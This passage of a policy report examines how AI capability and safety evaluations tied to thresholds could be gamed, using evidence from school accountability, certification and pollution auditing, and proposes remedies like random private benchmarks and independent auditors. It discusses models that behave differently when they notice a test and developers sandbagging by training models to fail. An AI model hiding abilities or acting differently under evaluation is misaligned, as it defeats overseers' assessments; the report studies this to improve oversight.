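Even so, the FDA's breakthrough designation encourages people to believe too much about a drug. When researchers offered doctors two drugs with the same safety, effectiveness, evidence and cost, 94% chose the one with the designation. The word "breakthrough" also raised the share of consumers who thought a drug was very or completely effective from 11% to 25%. This can happen even if the FDA says nothing false. The share of new drugs with the designation rose from 12% in 2013 to 35% in 2022.

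### Where the comparison with AI fails

Apart from the drug programme, these schemes mostly certify features and processes. An assessor can list 110 controls in advance and check whether a contractor has them, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI model can do. The model's score also depends on how evaluators elicit its capabilities.

In a security evaluation, a vendor passes if the laboratory finds nothing wrong, so it prefers a laboratory that doesn't search thoroughly. An AI developer facing a safety test or a capability restriction would have the same preference. But a developer that needed a high capability score to win a contract would want a laboratory that got the best possible performance from its model. Competition between laboratories could then improve elicitation, at least until they began to coach models on the questions. The history of laboratory shopping is therefore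 a good guide to what might happen with AI safety certificates, but not with rewards for capability.

A developer can change an AI model after its evaluation, and some models behave differently when they notice a test. Drug trials measure performance without either problem, because a pill stays the same after its trial and can't recognise that it is in one. Changes after evaluation were already a problem for Common Criteria certification of operating systems that received monthly security updates.

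AI also develops faster than any of these products did. A two-year evaluation left Orange Book vendors selling outdated computers. After the same delay, an AI model would probably have several successors, and few agencies would still want to buy it.

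## Evidence from school test scores

The Chicago Heights experiment varied only the timing of teachers' bonuses. Texas went further in the 1990s, using the same exams to threaten weak schools and honour strong ones. The Texas pupils are now old enough for researchers to know how many finished college and what they earned.

### A sanction line and an honour line in one system

From 1993, Texas gave every school one of four ratings: Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. A high school's rating depended mainly on how many of its tenth-grade pupils, who are usually 15 or 16, passed exams in maths, reading and writing. From 1995, the state looked at the results of white, Black, Hispanic and poor pupils separately if the group was large enough, and the weakest result decided the rating. If 90% of white pupils passed maths but only 45% of poor pupils did, the rating was based on the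 45%. The weakest result was in maths more than 90% of the time.

The line below Acceptable worked like a restriction threshold. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure. The state seldom took either step, but newspapers printed the ratings and principals believed their jobs depended on them. The line above Acceptable was closer to a privilege threshold, because schools above it gained public recognition and highly rated schools could receive bonuses of up to $5,000.

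In 1995, an Acceptable school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in every group that counted. This minimum rose by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. The minimum for a Recognized school was 70% at first, 75% in 1997 and 80% from 1998.

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, used these increases to compare pupils who attended the same school in different years. A school that could expect 35% of its weakest group to pass, give or take 2.5 points, was safe from a Low-Performing rating in 1995, had an even chance of one in 1997, and was very likely to get one in 1998. Its pupils in 1998 were probably much like those in 1995, but the school was under far more pressure.

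The researchers predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then estimated how likely the school was to get each rating. They compared year groups whose school was at risk of a Low-Performing rating, or had a chance of a Recognized one, with year groups whose school was almost certain to be rated Acceptable. The data covered 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The researchers counted every pupil under the first high school they attended, so a school couldn't improve its figures by getting weak pupils to leave.

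The pass rate in tenth-grade maths rose from 57% to 78% in six years, but exam results alone wouldn't have settled whether pupils benefited, because Texas published the questions after each exam and changed the content very little. Studies of such systems have often found much smaller gains on tests that carry no consequences. Deming and colleagues therefore also looked at college records and at earnings at age 25, which a school would find very hard to fake.

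The effects were largest for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. The table compares those in a year group under pressure with similar pupils in a safe year group.

| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School near the Low-Performing line | School near the Recognized line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points (may be chance) |
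| Newly placed in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about one in twenty of these pupils earned a degree, so a change of 1.3 percentage points is substantial. Their average earnings at 25 were about $14,000, so the gain was about 2% and the loss about 5%. Stronger pupils neither gained nor lost much in the long run.

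The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. When the researchers also let a school's risk vary with each year's intake, the estimated gain in maths passes near the Low-Performing line fell from 4.7 points to 1.5, and the estimated gain in degrees fell from 1.3 to 0.6. Near the Recognized line, the estimated loss of degrees grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, while the estimated loss of earnings hardly changed.

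Special education probably explains much of the harm. Pupils in special education could take the exam, but their scores didn't count towards the school's rating, and they could graduate without passing. Normally, about 2% of low-scoring pupils moved into special education between eighth and tenth grade. In schools near the Recognized line, the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, which more than doubled it. Low-scoring pupils in these schools also took fewer maths courses. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special-education placement, the long-run losses disappeared.

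### Whether the honour caused the gaming

This evidence may seem to show that schools respond to threats by teaching and to rewards by cheating. If AI developers responded the same way, governments should be wary of thresholds that unlock privileges.

But the schools near the two lines differed greatly in size and pass rate. Those near the Low-Performing line had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, of whom 56% had passed eighth-grade maths, leaving roughly 93 who had failed. Those near the Recognized line had an average of 114, of whom 84% had passed, leaving roughly 18 who had failed.

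The arithmetic of pass rates also favours exclusion when the line is high. Suppose N pupils count towards the rating, P of them pass, and the required share is T. The school reaches the line if

P ≥ T × N.

A school can reach a required pass rate by getting more pupils to pass or by excluding pupils who would fail. Each exclusion reduces the number of passes the school needs by 0.8 when the required rate is 80%, but by only 0.4 when it is 40%.

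| A school about 3 points short of the line | Extra passes needed | Or exclusions needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 212 pupils, 78 pass, line at 40% | 7 | 17 |
| 114 pupils, 88 pass, line at 80% | 4 | 4 |

A principal might move four pupils into special education without anyone noticing, but moving seventeen would be much harder. The real numbers were often smaller, because a school might have to improve only its weakest group. This would be true even if Texas had swapped the consequences, honouring schools that reached 40% and punishing those that missed 80%.

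Deming and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Accountability Work?* (2016), a shorter account of the study, where they write that schools chose "the path of least resistance". For schools near the Low-Performing line, that meant helping many pupils, partly by adding staff to remedial classes, while schools near the Recognized line removed a few pupils from the count.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing schools near the same rating threshold. Among schools with a chance of the Recognized rating, those where fewer pupils had failed in eighth grade had larger increases in special-education placements, and their pupils did worse later. Among schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating, pupils benefited more where the year group was larger and more of them had failed. Schools within each group faced the same consequence, so the consequence can't explain these differences.

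In Texas, however, the sanction was always tied to the low line and the honour to the high one. Schools near the honour line also had far fewer poor and minority pupils. The results therefore don't rule out that the kind of consequence also mattered.

### Exemptions under threat and for honour

Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, studied exemptions across Texas schools, including primary schools, in the same period. Schools could leave pupils out of the count if they were in special education, had limited English, were absent on exam day or had recently arrived in the district. On average, about a quarter of pupils didn't count. Many of these exemptions were sensible, since a school shouldn't look worse because it teaches many disabled children.

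To find out which exemptions were strategic, Cullen and Reback compared ethnic groups in the same school and year. If Black pupils' expected pass rate was keeping a school from a higher rating, exempting some of them would help, while exempting white pupils would do little. In years when Hispanic or Black pupils' expected pass rates limited a school's rating, the school exempted up to 7% more Hispanic pupils (2.3 percentage points) and 14% more Black pupils (3.9 percentage points) than it otherwise would have. White pupils' exemptions didn't rise in the same way.

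Cullen and Reback also calculated how much a few more exemptions would improve each school's chance of a higher rating. When this advantage grew strongly from one year to the next, a school became about 11% more likely to increase its exemptions. But a larger advantage didn't lead to a larger increase in the exemption rate, so schools don't seem to have pursued exemptions as far as they could. Cullen and Reback call the strategic behaviour moderate.

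Cullen and Reback found no sign that schools responded differently when trying to escape a low rating than when trying to reach a high one. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that rewards cause gaming and threats don't. It isn't strong, though, because they give no figures for the comparison and very few schools ever fell into the lowest category, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

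A Florida study they cite found that schools at risk of failing became more likely to reclassify low-scoring pupils as disabled after the state introduced its testing system. To avoid a sanction, these schools used the same trick that Texas high schools used to win an honour.

Texas began to count special-education pupils' scores in 1999. According to research that Cullen and Reback cite, the share of these pupils who took the exams had been growing but then began to fall. Some schools may have switched from excluding pupils' scores to keeping the pupils out of the exam. A later federal law required schools to test at least 95% of pupils, which limits exclusion of any kind but can put schools with many disabled pupils at a disadvantage.

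An AI developer could do something similar with the questions in a test. Suppose its model solves 76 of 100 tasks and needs 80% to qualify for a privilege. If the developer persuades the testers to drop five of the failed tasks as faulty, the score becomes 76 out of 95, or 80%. Some tasks really are faulty, as OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a task was dropped because it was faulty or because dropping it raised the score.

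Under a restriction, the developer would want to remove tasks that the model solved, which is easier when the threshold is low. A model that solves 42 of 100 tasks falls below a threshold of 40% if the developer gets four solved tasks removed. A model that solves 82 falls below a threshold of 80% only if the developer gets eleven removed. So removing tasks becomes less effective for avoiding a restriction as the threshold rises, although it becomes more effective for winning a privilege.

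### Why teachers in New York raised marks

Schools can also get better results by changing the marks. To graduate, high-school pupils in New York State had to pass the Regents exams in five core subjects. A pupil once needed only 55 out of 100 in each for the most basic diploma, but by 2008 nearly everyone starting high school needed 65. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers.

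In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined about 1.6 million of these exams from New York City. With honest marking, the number of pupils should change smoothly from one score to the next. Instead, there were too few pupils just below 55 and 65 and too many at those scores or just above. The researchers estimated the smooth pattern and measured how far the actual scores differed from it. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 6% of all core exams between 2004 and 2010, and more than 40% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

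Honest corrections can't explain the surplus. State guidelines told teachers to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, but honest re-marking would have spread the corrected scores more widely. Almost all the surplus in those subjects was at exactly 55 or 65. The guidelines may still have made inflation easier, because they gave teachers a second look at the papers that needed only a few more points.

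In February 2011, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the suspicious scores. The state banned second marking that May, which cut the inflation by about 80%. The city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools graded the papers. About half of its high schools took part in June 2012, and the rest followed by 2013. The table shows the share of scores just short of 65 that teachers inflated.

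| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the trial schools only | 0.4% (may be chance) | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 results are good evidence that central marking removed the score manipulation that remained after the ban. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central marking would have been enough by itself, because no school tried it without the ban.

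Teachers don't seem to have inflated scores because of pressure on their schools. They inflated 44.1% of marginal scores at schools that had missed their federal targets and 43.8% at schools that had met them. The rates were also almost identical at schools the city had graded D or F and schools it had graded A or B. Before either rating system existed, the rate was higher, about 60%. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for good results, teachers at those schools inflated slightly fewer marginal scores than teachers in the control group.

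But the bunching at 55 and 65 means the consequences for pupils did matter. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of barely failing, and that doing so had become normal in many schools. The practice also depended on who did the marking. A school's rate of inflation in a subject tended to persist when the same teachers stayed, but not when they changed.

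Inflating a score to help a pupil made the pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma. The drop probably occurred because some pupils who would otherwise have retaken the exam moved on without learning the basics.

An AI company's evaluators might be lenient for similar reasons. They know the people who built the model and may sincerely believe it deserves to pass. Removing their bonuses wouldn't reduce this leniency, but having outsiders grade the results might.

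The way a test is scored also affects how easily graders can inflate the results. New York's teachers inflated fewer scores in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions carried more weight, than in English and history, where essays carried more. Many AI capability tests leave little room for leniency because a program can check whether the model's code works, but there is much more room when someone has to judge whether a model gave "meaningful" help with a weapon.

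Second marking also has a parallel in AI. If a developer reruns only the evaluations with disappointing results, in case something went wrong, it will correct the errors that hurt it and keep the ones that helped, even if everyone involved is honest.

### Targets that rise after good results

Schools in Texas and New York wanted high scores whether they feared a sanction or hoped for an honour, so their behaviour can't show what an AI developer would do if a high score brought a restriction. A scheme that makes things harder later for those who do well now is a better guide.

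North Carolina introduced such a scheme in the 1996–97 school year. Teachers and principals earned a bonus if their pupils' scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. This was fairer to schools with weak pupils than one target for everyone, but a good year raised the next year's target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, starts from a simple model of it. Suppose a school earns b for every point by which it beats its target, and the target is α times last year's score. An extra point this year brings in b now but raises next year's target by α points. If δ is how much the school values next year's money compared with this year's, the extra point is worth only

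b(1 − δα).

With b at 10, and α and δ both at 0.9, that comes to 1.9 instead of 10.

Real pupils complicate this in two ways. They keep some of what they learn, which helps them reach the higher target. They also leave, and the school then has no target to meet for them. Macartney used these departures to test for the ratchet effect. Some schools in North Carolina ended at grade five, while others kept their pupils until grade eight. In a school that ended at grade five, a high score in that grade raised only another school's target. A school that went up to grade eight faced three more years of higher targets for the same pupils.

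Suppose each extra point in grade five raises the next target by 0.9 points, while pupils keep 0.6 points of the gain. The extra point is still worth 10 to a school that ends at grade five, but only about 5 to one that goes up to grade eight, because it raises the targets by more than it raises pupils' scores in each of the next three years.

As the model predicts, fifth-grade scores were slightly higher where the school ended at grade five, by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation. The schools that went up to grade eight also differed in other ways, such as being mostly rural. Macartney therefore compared how scores changed in each kind of school when the bonuses began, and how this change differed between grades four and five. Other influences could still explain the result, but only if they began at the same time as the bonuses and affected the gap between the two kinds of school differently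 in each grade.

Macartney attributes more than half of the effect to teachers' effort. The rest came from principals moving teachers between grades.

Another result fits the model. A test at the start of grade three set the baseline for that year's target but earned no bonus, so schools had a reason to want low scores on it. Scores in grades three to five rose after the reform, but scores on this baseline test hardly did. This is weaker evidence, because teachers who ignored a test without a bonus would have produced the same pattern.

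Officials might eliminate the ratchet by raising each target by no more than pupils could be expected to retain. But the target would then be easier to beat, which could weaken the incentive to do well in the current year.

The North Carolina results are closer to sandbagging than anything in Texas or New York, but teachers who hold back save effort, and their pupils actually learn less. A developer that sandbags hides an ability its model still has. The comparison works better for a developer that decides not to elicit its model's best performance, because that also saves effort.

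AI companies can also prefer the opposite baseline from schools. If a restriction applies when a company's progress doubles, as under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a company that wanted to avoid the restriction would prefer its earlier progress to look fast. But if a government rewarded companies for improving their models' security, they would prefer their earlier security to look poor.

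### Teachers who set their own targets

AI companies set most of the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Teachers in one school district in the south-eastern United States similarly set the targets that determined their bonuses. Each autumn, they chose the score that each of their pupils should reach in the spring. A teacher got a bonus only if at least half of the pupils reached their targets. The bonus was proportional to the share who did, up to $5,000, or about a tenth of an average salary.

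In *Making a Tough Choice*, Atteberry and LaCour (2021) examined about 34,000 targets from seven schools over four years and found that many teachers did not set the very low targets that a teacher who cared only about the money would have set. Pupils met only 43% of the targets on the state English test, 61% on the state maths test, and 60% and 65% on two other tests.

Pupils can miss easy targets as well as ambitious ones, so Atteberry and LaCour compared each target with a statistical prediction based on the pupil's background and earlier scores. On the state English test, the typical target was about a quarter of a standard deviation above the prediction. On the other three tests, it was close to the prediction, though slightly below it on one of the maths tests. Targets varied widely. On the state English test, nearly a third were at least half a standard deviation above the prediction,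 and a similar number were at least that far below.

Bonuses did seem to influence the targets teachers set the next year. On the state maths test, teachers who missed the bonus in their first year had set targets 0.6 standard deviations above the prediction, and their pupils met only 18% of them. The next year they chose easier targets, and their pupils met 58%. But teachers who had started with very easy targets and earned large bonuses made their targets harder, although this put their bonuses at risk. Some of this convergence is probably due to chance, because Atteberry and LaCour grouped teachers by their first-year results, and unusual years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

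The targets also contained useful information. When a teacher set a pupil a higher target on one test than on another, the pupil tended to do better on that test. The teacher may have known something that the earlier scores didn't show, or the higher expectation may itself have helped. An AI company likewise knows more about its models than a regulator does, which is a reason to let the company help choose its thresholds.

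However, the teachers had less freedom than AI companies do. A principal reviewed every target, and the district chose the tests and recorded the results. A company that sets its own restriction threshold usually does all of this itself. A high threshold is easier for the company because the restriction then applies later. The teachers who made their targets easier did so after missing a bonus, so a company may be most tempted to raise its threshold just after the old one has delayed a product.

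## Test designs that make an honest result pay

New York ended score inflation by changing who marked the exams, although pupils still gained as much from passing. A government that relies on AI evaluations could likewise change the test without changing the consequences of the result. Most designs for such tests exist only in theory, but economists have tried one, a different way of hiring auditors, on hundreds of factories in India.

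### Private benchmarks drawn at random

A developer can train its model for the kinds of task a benchmark includes, as the experiment with Arena's data showed, and neglect everything else. If a benchmark covers programming and mathematics in English, the developer can honestly improve its model at both without making it any better at medical questions in Hindi.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), treat this as a game. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then decides what to train its model for. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire reward. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society, but it knows only some of them. The developer may know others, since large AI companies have private benchmarks.

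If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based on such a list can guarantee the best outcome. Under any rule, a different model could do much better on an important task outside the list, and the developer would have no reason to build that model. A longer list doesn't fix this, because the evaluator can't add tasks it has never thought of.

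If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private pool, the developer has to guess what the pool contains. Its best strategy is to train for every task that might be in the pool, with more weight on the likelier ones. If it suspects that the pool contains medical questions in Hindi, it will train for them, even if the evaluator has never thought of them. The evaluator can therefore make better use of the developer's knowledge by revealing less about the pool. But a developer that correctly guesses that the pool contains only programming and mathematics will ignore everything else, just as it would if the pool were public.

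The developer also learns about the pool from each round of testing. Suppose that F tasks matter, the evaluator never updates its pool, and the developer has seen m tasks. If the developer began with an accurate idea of what matters, then the loss to society from its specialising is at most

4Bm / (m + F),

where B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on a single task. The table uses F = 1,000. Its last column shows the standard error of a score if the evaluator uses all the revealed tasks in one test and the model solves about half of them.

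| Tasks revealed | Largest possible loss | Standard error of the score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.08B | 11 points |
| 50 | 0.19B | 7 points |
| 200 | 0.67B | 3.5 points |

These losses are upper limits, and the actual losses could be lower. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula adds no information once the developer has seen a third of the tasks. The formula also assumes that the developer gives its first guess as much weight as F observations. A developer with less confidence in its guess would learn about the pool faster.

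Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score less precise. A test of 20 tasks can't reliably distinguish a model with a true score of 45 from one with a true score of 55, which is a serious weakness if a contract depends on reaching 50.

An evaluator can improve its test by finding out what its pool of tasks lacks, for example from users who report failures that the benchmark didn't predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this using results from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large set of academic questions. They identified eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know only the tasks that drew on four of them. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its pool, but rose at first and then fell if it corrected the pool in every round. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which is how many benchmarks work today. Updating quickly is hard,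 though. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Random private benchmarks therefore help against narrow training but not against sandbagging, because in the theoretical model, the developer wants a high score. When a high score triggers a restriction, random selection would stop a developer from training its AI to fail a few known chemistry questions. The developer could still train the AI to fail at chemistry in general, or submit it without the tools it needs to do well. Private tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work, as with the classified benchmark behind the US covered-model label.

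### A pass mark stricter than the real standard

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) assume that applicants will cheat when it benefits them, and work out which test serves the regulator best. One of their examples is car emissions testing, where some manufacturers installed software that reduced a car's emissions only during the test.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, an applicant can secretly falsify its result at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The regulator wants to approve every applicant that meets the real standard and no others. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator should set a working standard stricter than the real one.

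The earlier example shows why. A privilege is worth 10 and raising a score costs 1 per point, so a pass mark of 50 lets through models with a true capability as low as 40. The regulator wants to approve only models with at least 50. If it raises the pass mark to 60, developers with models between 50 and 60 inflate their scores and pass, but below 50 the inflation would cost more than the privilege is worth. The regulator approves exactly the models it wanted to, even though many of the scores are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to rely on it.

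Sometimes the regulator can't raise the pass mark high enough to deter cheating. Suppose the real standard is 95 out of 100 and the regulator raises the pass mark to 100, the maximum. Approval is worth 10 to a developer whose model scores 92, and inflating the score to 100 would use up 8 of that, so cheating would still leave a gain of 2. The best test then gives some models below the real standard a chance of approval. If a model that scores 92 is approved 20% of the time, an honest score is also worth 2, and the developer gains nothing by cheating. The regulator approves one in five such models instead of all of them.

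The less it costs to inflate a score, the less useful even the best possible test becomes. If each point of inflation cost only 0.5 and models were spread evenly along the scale, the regulator should approve a model with a perfect score only half of the time, because otherwise too many weak models would gain approval by inflating their scores. If inflating a score costs nothing, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect the falsification. A regulator that can see how much an applicant has falsified can discount the result accordingly.

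A regulator could probably defend the stricter pass mark as a safety margin, but that mark would penalise honest developers. A developer whose model has a true capability of 55 would fail if it refused to inflate the score, while a rival whose model has a true capability of 51 would pass by inflating its score. The regulator also has to know how much it costs developers to inflate a score. If it sets the pass mark at 60 because it believes that each extra point costs 1, but the real cost is 0.5, models with a true capability of only 40 can pass.

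The lottery would be much harder to defend. If a model failed the test, won approval in a random draw and then caused harm, the official responsible would have no good way to justify the approval. Developers whose models got the same score but lost the draw could also reasonably complain. For some privileges, the regulator could avoid the lottery by dividing the benefit. If the full privilege shortens a review by ten weeks, a model that scores 92 could get two weeks off. A developer that cares about its average gain would have the same reason to be honest as under the lottery, and models with the same score would get the same treatment. This wouldn't work for a single contract or a ban, which can't easily be divided.

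The same approach applies to restrictions. Suppose models with a capability of 50 or more need extra safeguards, and a developer gains 10 by avoiding them but loses 1 for each point it lowers its score. The regulator could apply the restriction from 40 upwards. A developer at 50 or above would then have to hide more than 10 points, so it would lose more than it gained. Developers of models between 40 and 50 would lower their scores to escape safeguards their models didn't need.

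So this design deters developers from sandbagging, as long as hiding ability is expensive. If it costs only 0.1 per point, the regulator needs a margin of 100 points, which is the whole scale. The cost may be about that low for AI when a developer can hide ability just by testing half-heartedly. The regulator should then first make hiding ability more expensive, for instance by sending in its own testers.

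### One test for rewards and another for measurement

*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) argues that American school tests fail because officials use them both to track what pupils know and to judge teachers.

To compare this year's pupils with last year's, testers have to repeat some questions or use ones already tried on other pupils. Otherwise a higher average could mean that pupils had improved or the exam was easier. In many systems, at least a fifth of the questions come from the previous year's exam. Teachers who get hold of an old exam can drill their pupils on those questions. They can also coach pupils on the formats of new questions, which tend to be familiar because testers keep the formats that gave consistent results.

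Neal proposes two tests. One would repeat questions to measure progress and have no consequences for teachers. The other would decide rewards and use new questions in unpredictable formats. Its scores wouldn't be comparable from year to year, but officials would need them only to rank pupils who took the same test. Barlevy and Neal describe a bonus scheme that works this way, and the Chicago Heights researchers also paid teachers according to how their pupils ranked against similar pupils.

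An AI buyer could likewise follow the industry's progress on a stable benchmark and write a new test for each contract. This would make it harder for developers to win contracts by training on old questions. Ranking models is enough when a contract has one winner, but not when a consequence depends on a model's score reaching a threshold. The highest-ranked model on a new hacking test might be harmless, or all the models might be dangerous.

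Neal accepts that coaching does less damage when a test only has to select people. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money learning tricks for the entrance exam, but if the best applicants learn the tricks as easily as everyone else, the exam still ranks them correctly. The same would be true of AI contracts only if good developers were at least as skilled at gaming as bad ones, and nothing guarantees that.

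Separating the tests is also harder for AI than for schools. A teacher gains little from pupils' scores on a test without consequences, but a developer can use almost any published score in its advertising. If a government's measurement test revealed a dangerous ability, officials could hardly ignore it, and once developers expected officials to act, the test would have consequences. Publishing only an industry average wouldn't protect individual companies much, because there are so few leading developers. The same model would take both tests, so if its developer had trained it to do badly at hacking, it would probably do badly on both.

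Comparing two tests can still expose gaming if the developer can't tell which one unlocks contracts and which one triggers restrictions. A model that improves by 20 points on the contract test and by 2 on the restriction test has probably been coached. A model that does much worse on the restriction test may be hiding some of its ability. Neal notes that two tests never cover exactly the same material, so a gap in scores is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

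### Auditors whom factories couldn't choose

Better questions don't help much if the tester wants the developer to pass. Laboratory shopping in security certification showed how testers can come to want this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors were already barred from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so it seems auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

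The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Other factories paid an average of about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
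- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated some readings at the factories that still chose their own auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
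| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports, but readings still clustered just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors kept making up figures. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the reform applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

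Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they risked the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at factories outside the reform inflate the 0.21 estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

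Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers argue that the changes depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in customers even if audits were checked. Without checks, factories could pay their assigned auditors on the side.

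This is better evidence about AI restrictions than the school studies, because factory owners want low readings, just as developers want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Bad results also had consequences where the experiment took place. In the year before it, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once.

### Who would pay the AI assessors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that philanthropists and AI companies currently fund outside assessors of AI models. They discuss alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these alternatives because there is so little research on how well they work.

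OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that large developers should have to hire an independent auditor every year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the auditor would depend on the company it audits. She suggests making companies rotate auditors or letting someone else choose them. She also questions whether private assessors are needed at all. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many products for officials to assess, but there are only about five leading AI developers, so a government could do the work itself.

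The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a compromise for the US covered-model process. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, and government agencies would make the final decisions. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they could still feel pressure from the Department of Defense, which would choose them and also buys powerful hacking tools.

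The Gujarat reforms would need some changes before they could work for AI. The engineers usually repeated a pollution reading within a couple of weeks, using the same method, and could expect a similar result. But a second AI assessor might get a much higher score by eliciting the model's abilities better, even if the first was completely honest. A bonus for matching scores would also reward two teams that were equally lazy. On a test of dangerous abilities, it would be better to cut the first team's pay if the second found something it had missed. On a test for a privilege, the first team should lose pay if the second couldn't reproduce the high score on new questions.

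Random assignment would also be less effective for AI evaluations. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If only three organisations were qualified to assess a model, each developer would soon be assigned the same one again, and both would expect this. But there are so few leading models that a second team could check all of them, rather than a fifth of them.

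A central pool wouldn't make assessors fully independent either. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may soften its conclusions to keep its access for the next model. METR's unpaid study of Anthropic still depended on records that the company supplied. A regulator would have to guarantee assessors access as well as pay.

### Rewarding thorough tests whatever they find

A government could instead reward a developer for testing thoroughly and disclosing the results, good or bad. Unlike a scheme of countervailing incentives, this wouldn't require officials to match a benefit to a burden for each company. The difficulty is telling a thorough test from one done for show.

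Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that reporting it would cause a delay that costs the developer 10. A thorough test costs 2 and always finds the ability if it exists, while a test for show costs nothing and never finds it. Thorough testing costs the developer 5 on average, so a reward of 6 would make it worthwhile. But if officials can't tell the tests apart, the developer can test for show, collect the 6 and avoid any delay.

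The developer will test properly only if it expects to be penalized for missing something. Suppose outsiders later discover half of the dangerous abilities missed by tests done for show. The developer then has a 15% chance of exposure, and the penalty for exposure would have to be more than 33 to make thorough testing the better choice. Taking back the reward of 6 would be far too small a penalty.

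A legal safe harbour, which would protect developers from some penalties or lawsuits, could be a valuable reward for testing. But if it covered harm from abilities that the developer's tests had missed, it would remove the risk that makes thorough testing worthwhile. It would be better to cover the problems that developers find and disclose. If faster review of a developer's fixes cut the cost of reporting a dangerous ability from 10 to 4, thorough testing would cost 3.2 on average instead of 5. Exposure would then have to cost only about 21 to make thorough testing worthwhile.

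OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors" but, as Khan points out, leaves open whether following the rules would protect a company from liability or only serve as evidence that it had taken care. Treating compliance only as evidence seems safer, because a court could still ask whether the tests were any good.

The EU already has a conditional scheme roughly like this. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign and follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI are presumed to comply with the AI Act. The code requires independent evaluations, but only if the company can find qualified assessors. This exception is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to look hard for them.

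Another type of safe harbour protects outside researchers instead of developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports legal protection for people who test AI models in the public interest, similar to what some cybersecurity researchers have. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for this protection in an open letter in March 2024. Without it, researchers may be reluctant to run tests that break a company's terms of use.

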